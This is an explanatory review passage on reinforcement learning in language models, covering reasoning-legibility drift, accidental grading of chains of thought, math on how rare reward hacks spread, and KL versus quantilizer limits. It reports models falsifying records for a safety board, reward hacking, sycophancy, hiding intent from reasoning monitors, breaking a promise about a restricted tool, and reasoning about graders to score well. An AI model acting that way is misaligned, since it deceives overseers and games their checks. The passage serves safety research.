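The odd language continued in models after o3. In tests by Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI systems for deception, 0.55 percent of the reasoning tokens from GPT-5.3-Codex were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016 percent for GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the foreign words often made sense in the surrounding English sentences and were more frequent when the reasoning had fallen into repetitive loops.

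AISI examined GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026 and found its reasoning more compressed than that of GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that people could generally follow the reasoning, but that it contained more phrases whose meaning was unclear. AISI expected that a reader with the right context would understand some of these phrases. AISI tested only single exchanges, but had preliminary evidence that the reasoning may become less legible in later turns of longer tasks.

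Anthropic observed something similar in Mythos 5, whose reasoning was somewhat denser and contained more jargon than that of earlier Claude models. Users have also complained about the prose Claude models write for them. One online tool translates "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge."

The newest models therefore seem to have moved toward terse, private-sounding shorthand more than toward strings like o3's. Closed developers release few raw transcripts, so outsiders can't measure the trend properly.

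### Why the words change

The change in wording could be an improvement. Shorter or more specialized language might let a model think more efficiently, and many developers penalize long reasoning. Jose's strongest evidence for this view is an experiment that cut reasoning off at a legibility threshold and found that accuracy fell by 53 percent, so the illegible text seems to have helped the model answer correctly. Illegible text is also more common on hard questions, which is consistent with this view.

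But cutting a chain of thought short removes computation along with the odd words, because a model does some computation for every token it writes. The model also has to answer from reasoning that breaks off in an unfamiliar way. Replacing the odd words with the same number of neutral ones would be a cleaner test of whether their meaning matters.

DeepSeek-V3.2's shorthand gives some reason to doubt the efficiency explanation. DeepSeek had penalized long reasoning, and on puzzles about the order of events the model dropped verbs and shortened the names of animals. The abbreviations often saved no tokens. "Dg" takes two tokens while "Dog" takes one, and writing out one passage in full shortened it from 92 tokens to 89. The model's occasional Chinese included a mistake that people make on phonetic keyboards, confusing two characters with the same sound. A language model doesn't type, so it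 probably learned the mistake from people's hurried notes. In this case, RL seems to have moved the model toward a different kind of human writing.

Much of the strange text may instead be left over from training and have little function. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so if a model reasons well, writes an out-of-place word and then answers correctly, training reinforces that word along with the reasoning. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins in red socks and keeps wearing them. In one small experiment, a model learned a hidden rule for approving loans while writing out its reasons. When the researchers later made it answer without reasoning, its decisions were mostly the same.

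Jose favored a version of this explanation in a comment on the essay, suggesting that the odd tokens carry no meaning but have come to trigger useful computation. If so, removing them should hurt performance only a little. The 53 percent loss is larger than that, but the truncation also removed other tokens. Another comment quoted Meta's report on a coding model, which found that gibberish usually earned less reward and became rarer early in RL. It could become more common later, when some attempts that contained gibberish happened to succeed.

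A model's wording can also drift for reasons unrelated to good reasoning. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and a phrase that doesn't affect the result appears in two of its eight attempts. There is a one-in-four chance that both attempts succeed, so training makes the phrase more likely, and a one-in-four chance that both fail, so training makes it less likely. Over many steps, the phrase becomes more or less common by accident. A KL penalty toward a fixed reference model would pull the phrase back toward its original frequency, but many developers have weakened or dropped that penalty.

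Sullivan and Koller (2026) formalize this argument in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. They define language drift as KL(human ‖ π), where "human" is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write. They prove that RL on correct answers alone sets no upper limit on this drift, because the reasoning can change arbitrarily without changing the reward. Supervised fine-tuning does limit it, because the model must keep assigning probability to the example text.

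However, this measure of drift is an odd choice for this purpose because, like the measure that best predicted forgetting in *RL's Razor*, it barely responds to new behavior. A model that wrote gibberish half the time and perfectly human reasoning the other half would have a drift of only 0.69 nats.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and they conclude that readable reasoning may be impossible to preserve without hurting performance. The theorem doesn't fully support this conclusion, because being more accurate than people also counts as drift. If people get a problem wrong half the time and a model gets it wrong once in a million attempts, the model has a drift of at least 6.2 nats even if it reasons in flawless English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that drift can come entirely from changes in the answers, but argue that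 on problems people can't solve, a correct answer after human-like reasoning would mean that the words had changed their meaning. This argument doesn't apply to problems people sometimes solve, because a model can learn to use the human reasoning that works.

Their experiment gives more direct evidence. They trained three small base models on grade-school mathematics, using either DAPO or supervised fine-tuning, with five random seeds for each. To measure legibility, they gave three other small models part of a chain of thought without the question, and recorded how often those models predicted the answer it was leading to.

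| Model | Base model, correct on first or last answer | After RL | After supervised fine-tuning | Legibility of RL reasoning relative to supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The RL versions of Llama and Gemma were harder to follow than the supervised versions, even when Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints with similar accuracy. Qwen showed almost no difference. It could already solve most of the problems, and about two thirds of its gain came from learning to stop after the first answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drifts when RL has to discover new behavior rather than bring out existing behavior. If so, the brake on drift is weakest on the hard tasks where developers most want RL to succeed.

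Separate runs of Llama and Gemma also became harder for one another to read, which suggests that each run's writing changed in a different way. But three models and one dataset can't establish a general rule, and Qwen differs from the other two in more than its starting ability. The supervised models had also learned to imitate the dataset's solutions, whose style the readers may already have known.

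Later safety training may also have contributed to o3's strange language. A researcher who worked on the original study at first blamed RL for all of it, then saw versions of the model from before safety training. Those versions used words in unfamiliar senses but lacked the extreme repetition of "disclaim" and "illusions". OpenAI's safety training included supervised fine-tuning on chains of thought, so that stage may have contributed more than RL to the most famous examples. Sullivan and Koller prove a finite limit on drift for supervised fine-tuning, but such a limit evidently doesn't guarantee readable text.

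Deliberate concealment seems a less likely cause. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested whether 13 models could follow simple rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lowercase. No frontier model succeeded more than 15.4 percent of the time, and one small open model's success rate fell more than tenfold during RL. Models with so little control over their reasoning are unlikely to have invented a code. This argument is weaker for newer models, since Astra followed AISI's instructions in 93 percent of samples.

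People who have studied these transcripts disagree about what RL does to written reasoning by default. Some think a faulty training process produced o3's language, because more capable models from several other developers write more clearly. Others answer that those developers may have trained their models to write clearly. The first group objects that this argument could be used to dismiss any readable model. The most useful evidence comes from runs whose methods are public, such as R1-Zero and the 7-billion-parameter test. In those runs, language drifted when nothing corrected it, but only mildly compared with o3.

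### Why Claude's readable reasoning is hard to interpret

Anthropic says it directly rewarded Claude's written reasoning until recently, so Claude is not the strong evidence it would otherwise be that RL leaves reasoning readable. Anthropic stopped with the Claude 4.5 models, but it first fine-tuned them on reasoning written by earlier models, so they could have inherited a readable style.

Training accidents further complicate the question. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. It occurred only in office work, tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, and a small set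 of science and engineering problems. A separate error had exposed far fewer of Opus 4.6's chains of thought near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had no clear policy on whether to avoid such exposure.

A grader that can see the reasoning may give lower scores to text that is garbled or admits to cheating. Training would then favor reasoning that looks clear and innocent, regardless of what the model does next. OpenAI found in 2025 that models under strong supervision of this kind can learn to hide their intent while continuing to misbehave.

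The accidents may not have made Claude's reasoning readable. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks Claude writes down less of its reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because of Anthropic's training, but he doubts that the accidents were the main cause. Claude doesn't sharply separate its private reasoning from its visible output, so rewards for good output can also shape the reasoning. A grader with no instructions about the reasoning also might not make it more readable, since direct training on o3's reasoning seems to have made it less readable.

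OpenAI's models are no longer a clean comparison. Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its graders from seeing the chain of thought, but OpenAI later disclosed that graders had seen it during some of the RL for its recent models. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes the disclosure and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. Neither developer's readable reasoning can now be used in the argument about priors as an example of what RL on outcomes alone produces.

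### Strange words and strange actions

A model can change its wording a great deal without changing what it does. If each of 5,000 reasoning tokens diverges from the reference model by 0.05 nats, the reasoning adds 250 nats to the total KL divergence, even if the model chooses every action exactly as often as before. A serious change in behavior could also be hard to notice in that total, because making a one-in-a-million act certain adds only 13.8 nats.

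Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared o3's wording with its actions. In one test, the model had to fill in a private survey about the powers it wanted and then give a copy to a safety board, which would deny upgrades to a model that seemed to want too much power. As RL went on, the model reasoned more about oversight, but the rate at which it falsified the copy fluctuated with no significant net change. They also found no sign of the "bad boy" persona seen in emergent misalignment. These results are some evidence that odd vocabulary doesn't come with bad aims, but they are poor evidence that RL preserves good conduct, because the falsification rate was already high when the measurements began.

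Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor while its measured behavior improved. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning, so the flags could understate how often it misbehaved if they relied partly on that text.

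Readable reasoning doesn't guarantee ordinary behavior. In experiments by Golechha and colleagues, the KL penalty made chains of thought look more like honest problem-solving, but the models kept cheating. A model may also leave the important steps out of its written reasoning. AISI estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could solve problems that take a person under 4 minutes.

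RL can disturb wording unusually easily because a grader that checks only the answer doesn't score the wording. Actions that affect the answer are less free to drift at random, but many of an agent's actions don't affect its score, such as whether it asks before deleting an old file or leaves a stranger's account alone. If no grader checks them, outcome rewards protect these habits no better than they protected the English in o3's reasoning.

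## Can a strategy that starts out rare take over during training?

Suppose a reward hack appears in one attempt in 10,000 and earns slightly more reward than honest work. RL reinforces the hack whenever it appears, but most updates come from honest attempts. In the simplest models of this competition, a low starting probability delays the hack's rise but doesn't prevent it. The length of the delay depends on the training method, and honest work may improve enough in the meantime to remove the hack's advantage.

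### How fast a rare strategy grows

A simple case is a policy with only two strategies. The rare one has probability p and earns Δ more reward on average than the ordinary one. The average reward over all attempts is pΔ above the ordinary strategy's average, so the rare strategy has an advantage of (1 − p)Δ and the ordinary one −pΔ.

The policy gives each strategy a score and picks it with a probability proportional to e raised to that score. On average, a small training step changes each score by the learning rate η times the strategy's probability times its advantage. The rare strategy's score rises by ηp(1 − p)Δ, and the ordinary strategy's score falls by the same amount. The difference between the scores is the log-odds of the rare strategy, L = ln[p/(1 − p)], which therefore grows at the rate

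dL/dt = 2ηΔ p(1 − p)

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a large open-weight language model, gives the same equation with the reward gap measured in standard deviations. When p is small, the strategy's advantage is close to its maximum, but too few attempts use the strategy for this to have much effect. The log-odds grow fastest when the two strategies are equally common.

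Solving the equation gives the time a strategy needs to rise from a starting probability p₀ to half of all attempts:

T = [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)] / (2ηΔ)

For a rare strategy, the first term is by far the largest, so the time is roughly proportional to 1/p₀. The table gives times relative to the time for a strategy that starts at 1 in 100.

| Starting probability | Plain advantages | Advantages divided by the group's spread, very large groups | Log-odds rise at a constant rate |
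|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 93 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9,200 | 102 | 3 |

With plain advantages, a strategy that grows from 1 in 10,000 attempts to 50 percent spends half of that time reaching 2 in 10,000. It goes from 1 percent to 50 percent in the last 1 percent of the time. A developer who read 1,000 attempts at the halfway point would probably find no example of it.

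The middle column applies to standard GRPO. If each strategy's reward is constant and the groups are very large, the standard deviation of a group's rewards is Δ√(p(1 − p)), and dividing by it changes the growth rate to 2η√(p(1 − p)). This rate doesn't depend on the reward gap Δ, so a hack that scores 0.01 more than honest work grows as fast as one that scores a full point more.

A rare strategy almost never appears more than once in a group of eight attempts. When it appears once, dividing by the spread of the rewards gives it an advantage of about 2.6 whatever the reward gap Δ, compared with 0.875Δ for plain advantages. The time is again proportional to 1/p₀, but growth is about three times as fast for a gap of a full point and 15 times as fast for a gap of 0.2. Real rewards also vary within each strategy, which weakens the effect. In the lock-and-key games, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues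 found that dividing by the spread made the switch somewhat harder to learn, so the speed-up isn't general.

The last column shows that the long delay comes from learning in small steps from sampled attempts. If each stage of training reached its optimum under a KL penalty and the result became the next reference policy, the strategy's log-odds would rise by Δ/β per stage, no matter how rare it was. A strategy that started at 1 in 1,000,000 would then need only three times as many stages as one that started at 1 in 100.

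A KL penalty toward a fixed reference changes the growth equation to

dL/dt = 2ηp(1 − p) [Δ − β(L − L₀)]

where L₀ is the log-odds under the reference. At the start L equals L₀, so the penalty does nothing to slow the first steps. Its resistance builds up as the strategy spreads and stops the growth once the odds have risen by a factor of exp(Δ/β). With a reward gap of 0.2 and a coefficient of 0.04, that factor is about 148, and a hack that starts at 1 in 10,000 levels off at about 1.5 percent.

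These equations describe averages, but a real run might not sample the rare strategy at all. This is why Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict whether a switch would take hold from the expected number of successful groups.

### When an early lead decides the outcome

In July 2026 Geodesic, a group that studies how an AI model's state before RL affects its alignment, published a mathematical model with three possible actions. Two earn the same high reward and the third earns less. As in the growth equation, each action's score changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage. The two high-reward actions always have the same advantage, so the more common one gains more at every step. Geodesic proves that the ratio of its probability to the other's keeps rising and that it eventually dominates.

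The effect can be large. Suppose a model solves a problem honestly in 2 percent of attempts, hacks it in 1 percent and fails in the rest, and that both solutions receive full reward. Under Geodesic's equations, by the time training has reduced failures to 1 percent, about 97 percent of attempts are honest and 2 percent are hacks. Honest solutions are then about 50 times as common as hacks, whereas at the optimum under a KL penalty they would still be only twice as common. When a hack and an honest solution receive the same reward, RL without a penalty can favor the honest solution more strongly than the penalty does. It would favor the hack just as strongly if the hack had started at 2 percent and the honest solution at 1.

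Chance also affects the outcome. Geodesic simulated runs that began with the two good actions equally likely. With small batches and a high learning rate, whichever action happened to come up more often in the first few steps gained a lead, and the runs ended very differently.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes something similar in a real model, though in an unusual setup. Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B with GRPO on questions mostly about itself, and the model set its own reward by rating each answer from 0 to 9. The 60 runs used two versions of the rating request, but all began with the same model and the same prompts in the same order. One run ended with a model that claimed human-like feelings, another with a Party loyalist, and another with a model that wrote hyphenated word salad.

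Before training, the model always denied having feelings or being conscious, and afterward many versions claimed one or the other. But many of the trained models answered yes to almost any question, so these claims may not show a rare behavior taking over. Zhong tested each version on only 62 prompts, too few to tell whether the claims had started at a rate of 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. The reward also changed as the model did, unlike the fixed reward in Geodesic's simulations.

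Geodesic then gave the two successful actions different rewards. Honest work earns 0.8 on average because the model can solve only 80 percent of the tasks, while hacking always works and earns 1. At first nearly every attempt fails, so the average reward is close to zero and each strategy grows in proportion to its probability times its reward. Honest work pulls ahead if it starts more than 1.25 times as common as hacking.

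Once most attempts are honest, the average reward is about 0.8, so honest attempts have almost no advantage left, while a hack still has an advantage of about 0.2. A model with a good starting point therefore learns to work honestly first and then, with more training, learns to hack. In Geodesic's equations, the best-rewarded strategy always takes over eventually. When the simulation includes sampling noise, even a starting point that looks safe on average carries some risk of an early run of hacks.

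This result assumes that the average reward for honest work stays at 0.8. If the model learned to solve 99 percent of the tasks honestly, the reward gap between the hack and honest work would shrink to 0.01, and the hack would grow one-twentieth as fast under plain advantages. A low starting probability can therefore keep the hack rare while the model learns to solve the tasks honestly. It only delays the hack on tasks that the model never learns to solve honestly, such as those with faulty tests.

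A further version of the model applies the equal-reward result to an AI's reasons for acting. Two patterns of thought, one aligned and one misaligned, complete the training tasks equally well but lead to different behavior elsewhere. Both earn the same reward, so whichever is more common at the start wins, and the training results look identical either way. Geodesic cites an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues that produced this effect in language models by first fine-tuning them to mix the two patterns. Because the mixture was artificial, the experiment doesn't show how common misaligned reasons are in ordinary models before RL.

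Geodesic presents this as intuition rather than proof. The model has one task and a separate score for each action, while a language model shares its weights across everything it does. Geodesic lists both differences as things to test.

### Why varied training could favor reward-seeking

Most hacks work on one kind of task, but reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what the grader rewards and acting to obtain it, could help on many. The essay *Physics of RL* asks when such a habit would win if it started out rare. On each task, the model's average reward is

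R = ps + (1 − p)ℓ

where p is the share of attempts that involve reward-seeking, s is the average reward of those attempts and ℓ is the average reward of the others. The essay calls ℓ the local skill, because it comes from rules of thumb that work on one task and may not carry over to the next. The difference s − ℓ takes the place of Δ in the growth equation, but here both skills improve with training.

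On a single task, reward-seeking can take over only if it becomes common before the model learns to do the task equally well without thinking about the grader. This can happen if reward-seeking starts with a clear advantage and the task-specific skill improves slowly, or if the model gets better at reward-seeking very quickly, even without an initial advantage. Otherwise, reward-seeking stops earning extra reward and stays rare.

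Training on many tasks can help reward-seeking take over. If reasoning about the grader on one task makes the model more likely to do so on others, every task strengthens the same habit, while each task-specific skill has to develop separately. According to the essay, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to take over. This threshold is close to a straight line when plotted on logarithmic scales.

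As a rough calculation, suppose the local skill on each task needs a fixed amount of training to catch up. A rare habit with initial probability p takes off in a time proportional to 1/p, and N tasks that reinforce it equally shorten that time by a factor of about N. A habit that starts out ten times rarer would then need about ten times as many tasks to take off before the local skills catch up. A low prior would therefore protect less against a general strategy, which many tasks reinforce, than against a hack that works on one type of problem.

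The essay's result rests on these assumptions:

- Every attempt either involves reward-seeking or doesn't, and a single number describes the tendency on each task.
- Both approaches can eventually earn the full reward.
- The model improves at each approach in proportion to how often it uses it.
- Getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't make reward-seeking attempts any better, or the reverse.
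- The effects of different tasks on one another simply add up.
- The model trains on all the tasks in parallel.
- In the cases that produce the straight line, reward-seeking earns more on average at the start and carries over between tasks at least as well as local skills do.

The assumption that the two approaches don't help each other is probably the least realistic. A reward-seeking model still has to write a working program to please a grader, so it would benefit from ordinary programming skill. The essay argues that including this benefit would make it easier for reward-seeking to win. One reader objected that if reward-seeking depends on local skills anyway, its disadvantages might outweigh its benefits, and the essay's model has no term for those disadvantages. Another reader thought that motives specific to one task might make the best strategies for that task easier to find.

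The same pattern appeared in the essay's simulations with up to 10,000 tasks that varied in difficulty and in similarity to one another. These simulated the equations, not language models. To test a language model, the essay proposes fine-tuning it to reason about reward at a chosen rate, then training it on one task or many to see whether weaker starting tendencies take over when the tasks are more varied.

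Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework called the Trait Selection Decomposition. It breaks the change in how often a model shows a trait into the training pressures that cause it, and the researchers tested it on several models and RL setups. The framework predicts that more varied training favors strategies that work across tasks, even when total compute stays the same.

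*Physics of RL* gives each new task its own full share of training, so adding tasks also adds updates. If the total number of updates were fixed, the skill specific to each task would improve more slowly as the number of tasks grew, while a habit shared across tasks would keep most of its updates. Measuring the training pressure on a trait from sampled attempts requires some attempts that show the trait, which makes it hard to measure for a strategy that appears once in a million attempts.

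### Predicting what RL will amplify

Reflection tested the growth equation while training one of the two models it later merged into the final Beam. It trained this model for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. From a few dozen scored groups at the start of RL, the team measured how often the model showed a behavior and how much more or less reward that behavior earned. The equation's one remaining constant reflects the speed of learning. The team fitted it to a single completed run and reused the value for the others.

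A related equation predicts the rise in reward from how much rewards still vary within groups. Across 318 runs, its predictions for the separate parts of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the gains from RL, compared with 0.46 for a prediction based only on the starting model's pass@k. These figures are for gains in reward, not for the spread of particular behaviors.

For unwanted behaviors, such as excessive formatting and answers that follow a rigid template, Reflection reports only that the equation correctly predicted whether RL would amplify or suppress them under different reward functions. These behaviors were common enough to measure in a few dozen groups, so the test supports the equation for behaviors that are already visible, but its predictions about very rare ones remain untested.

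Reflection wanted its model to abstain when it didn't know the answer to a factual question, but the starting model rarely did. Reflection therefore fine-tuned it on examples in which 66 percent of the answers were abstentions, and only then used RL to reward abstaining over being wrong. It explained that "the behavior must be present before RL can reinforce it". The same obstacle would apply to a reward hack that is rare in the starting model.

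That obstacle gets smaller as the number of attempts grows. Beam's RL produced more than 100 million attempts in four weeks. A behavior with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt would have appeared about 100 times, which is nearly three times the threshold from the lock-and-key games.

Two models that score the same before RL can also improve at different speeds under the same reward. Reflection rewrote the example reasoning used in fine-tuning to make it shorter and less formulaic. The model's conversation scores before RL didn't change, but they rose much faster once RL began.

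Predictions for individual problems are weaker. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) used everything measurable in advance to predict which problems a model would get better at, with correlations of only 0.33 for one base model and 0.17 for another. The gains of an already trained checkpoint from another model family were better predictors, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.34. Separate training runs evidently improve performance on some of the same problems, so the outcome isn't only chance, but these gains were hard to predict before training.

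### Traits that spread without a reward

A trait can also spread without causing any reward, if it tends to occur in replies that succeed for another reason. Beginning in 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness and, within a few generations, also got spotted coats and floppy ears. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, used an equation from evolutionary biology to measure the same effect in RL. The Price equation gives the change in the average level of a trait, T, over one training step:

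ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

Here s is the amount of the trait in a reply, and ω is the factor by which the training step multiplied that reply's probability. The covariance is positive if training raised the probability of replies with the trait relative to the rest. The other term measures changes in the amount of the trait within the same reply, and it is zero for any trait that can be read from the text.

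For example, suppose 10 percent of replies are flattering, and a training step multiplies the probability of flattering replies by 1.18 and of all others by 0.98. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × (1.18 − 0.98) = 0.018, so the rate rises to 11.8 percent. If the rate started at one in a million, with the same difference between the multipliers, it would rise by only 0.2 in a million. If no reply shows the trait, the covariance is zero and selection can't make the trait more common.

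Soubki and colleagues then trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestions were right between 10 and 90 percent of the time, depending on the run. To measure sycophancy, the team gave the trained models wrong suggestions and checked whether changing the suggestion changed the answer.

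| Suggestions correct during training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong suggestion |
|---|---|
| No suggestions, 10% or 25% | None |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The model trained without suggestions learned to answer 99 percent of the test questions correctly when they came without a suggestion. A model that followed suggestions that were right half the time would earn only about half the possible reward. So in one run, a model learned a shortcut instead of a much better strategy, at least within the run's 100 updates. Geodesic's early-lead explanation fits this result well, since copying an answer is probably easier to learn than arithmetic.

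The shortcut wasn't rare, though. With four options, a model that guessed at random would agree with a quarter of the suggestions, so training had plenty of examples to reinforce from the beginning. The experiment shows that a habit training didn't target can spread when it starts out common.

The team also followed 15 features inside a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model as it learned to solve word problems. The covariance had a correlation of 0.98 with the changes between checkpoints. Features that occurred in correct answers at the start generally became more active. Most of the change happened within five steps, while accuracy kept improving after that. Again, none of the features was rare, because the team had selected only those active in at least 10 percent of samples.

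These close matches are less impressive as predictions than they look, because calculating ω requires the model from both before and after the training step. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for past changes, not to forecast a whole run. It can help a developer find out which habits a reward is spreading, if the developer measures those habits.

### Thinking about the grader in frontier models

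Schoen and Nitishinskaya's study of capabilities training for OpenAI's o3 gives evidence on how one such habit, metagaming, spread in a large model. In the study, metagaming means reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario, such as whether a hidden test will catch a shortcut.

In alignment tests, the share of attempts in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although OpenAI hadn't trained it on alignment tasks during this stage. The odds rose about 13-fold. In tests of engineering ability, o3 never mentioned being in an alignment test, but metagaming in the broader sense also rose.

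In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming became steadily more common while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise. Incentives did make a difference, since talk of being evaluated increased over training when the model learned that a high score on a quiz would block its deployment, but not when a low score would. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare in training during this period, so metagaming probably didn't spread mainly through successful hacks.

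A behavior that appears in 2 percent of attempts is uncommon but easy for RL to find, because a group of eight attempts has about a 15 percent chance of containing it. The 2 percent figure comes from alignment tests at the first checkpoint studied, so it doesn't measure the rate during training or in the base model. The study shows that RL can make an uncommon way of thinking much more common without anyone asking for it, but it can't show that the habit started out as rare as the exotic plans the prior is supposed to exclude.

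Later safety training had mixed effects. On the record-keeping test, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent and falsification from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. On the quiz, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent and misaligned actions from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the improvement on the record-keeping test reflects better motives or metagaming that the model no longer writes down.

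A model's written thoughts about a grader don't necessarily influence what it does. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believed about their graders and measured the effect on behavior. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks implying that graders reward one style of code and that OpenAI's leaders prefer another, and a second copy on documents implying the reverse. If each copy writes in the style its grader supposedly rewards, the model is following the grader over the leaders. The grader gap is the size of the difference in style between the two copies.

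The researchers applied the method to checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. The grader gap tended to grow from early checkpoints to late ones. In comparisons that didn't involve a grader, such as users versus OpenAI's leaders, the differences stayed small and fairly flat. The grader gap therefore grew not only because later checkpoints were better at absorbing the invented documents.

The same change affected honesty. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without the tool. The early checkpoint behaved much the same whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or finishing the task, but the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on that belief. In another example, a late checkpoint had to give a random odd number but noticed a stray note that a grader rewarded even numbers, and it answered 4.

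Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. After that training, the grader gap of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, rose from 33 to 86 points on one coding-style test. The gap changed much less for a hacking version of Kimi K2.5, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had picked up the habit less strongly.

The 33 points for the unmodified gpt-oss-120b suggest that siding with the grader can already be common in a released model. For o3, the small gap at the early checkpoint on the honesty tests is closer to evidence of a weak tendency that grew. But a gap measures how much a belief changes behavior, not how often the model would have acted on that belief unprompted. The early checkpoint had also been through some RL already.

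Højmark and colleagues point to signs of the same habit in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. During training, a monitor that reads the model's activations detected awareness of the grader in about 5 percent of sampled RL episodes. At that rate, nearly every training batch of ordinary size would contain examples, which RL would reinforce if they earned more reward.

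## Would another constraint work better than a KL penalty?

A KL penalty limits only an average, so researchers have proposed stricter limits on the same probabilities, limits on where an agent ends up, and better reference models.

### Choosing from the best 1 percent

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. A quantilizer ranks the outputs of a base distribution by score and picks one at random from the best-scoring fraction f. If f is 1 percent, each output in that fraction becomes 100 times more likely than under the base distribution, and the rest are never chosen. An output with a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution therefore has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being picked, however high it scores.

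This limits even harms that nobody has thought of. Let c(y) be the harm done by a reply y, which can be zero but not negative. Since π(y) never exceeds ρ(y)/f,

Σ π(y) c(y) ≤ (1/f) Σ ρ(y) c(y)

With f at 1 percent, the average harm is at most 100 times the base model's. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor also proved that no strategy with the same guarantee has a higher expected score. *When to use quantilization* explains that the guarantee requires a cap on how much likelier the strategy can make any act, because all the hidden harm might lie in a single act that it makes far likelier.

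A 1 percent quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from its base model. A KL cap of 4.6 nats permits this quantilizer, but it also permits a policy that makes the one-in-a-million act 380,000 times likelier. The logarithm of that ratio is only 12.8, and the policy's other replies bring the average down to 4.6. The chi-squared divergence is stricter because it averages the ratio itself:

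χ²(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(y) [π(y)/ρ(y)] − 1

The table compares three limits, each just loose enough to allow the 1 percent quantilizer.

| Quantity limited | Limit | Highest possible rate, if the act was one in a million | Highest possible rate, if it was one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio | 100 | 0.01% | 0.00001% |
| Average ratio (chi-squared plus 1) | 100 | 1% | 0.03% |
| Average log-ratio (KL) | 4.6 nats | 38% | 25% |

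Total variation distance, another common measure, does worse than KL. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. A cap of 1 percent lets a policy take an action with 1 percent probability even if the reference policy would never take it, whereas any finite KL cap rules that action out. Cohen and colleagues proved that when a policy maximizes reward under a total variation cap, only the actions with the highest expected reward become more likely, even if the reference is a perfect copy of a trustworthy person. This happens because total variation counts a shift in probability the same whichever action receives it. If the action with the highest expected reward is a hack, all of the shifted probability goes to it.

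A strong KL penalty can also cap the ratio. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the textbook optimum makes no reply more than exp(1/β) times likelier than it was under the reference, so a coefficient β of about 0.22 gives the same factor of 100 as the quantilizer. But developers now use coefficients far too small for this. Replacing the reference between stages would weaken a ratio cap too, since two stages that each allow a factor of 100 together allow 10,000.

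### What a ratio cap gives up

A ratio cap can leave room for useful learning. Raising honest success on a problem from 1 to 90 percent takes a ratio of 90. A cap of 90 limits a one-in-a-million hack to about 1 in 11,000, while a KL cap that allows the same improvement lets the hack reach 32 percent. The ratio cap limits learning much more on hard problems. If the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a 1 percent quantilizer, which caps the ratio at 100, solves it at most once in 100.

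The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. If the base model often causes some harm, a limit of 100 times as much gives no useful protection. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) analyzes a less obvious problem, caused by hidden benefits. Suppose one reply in a million does great harm that the score ignores, and another does equally great good. The base model looks harmless on average, but a quantilizer might keep the harmful reply and discard the good one. If hidden harms and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

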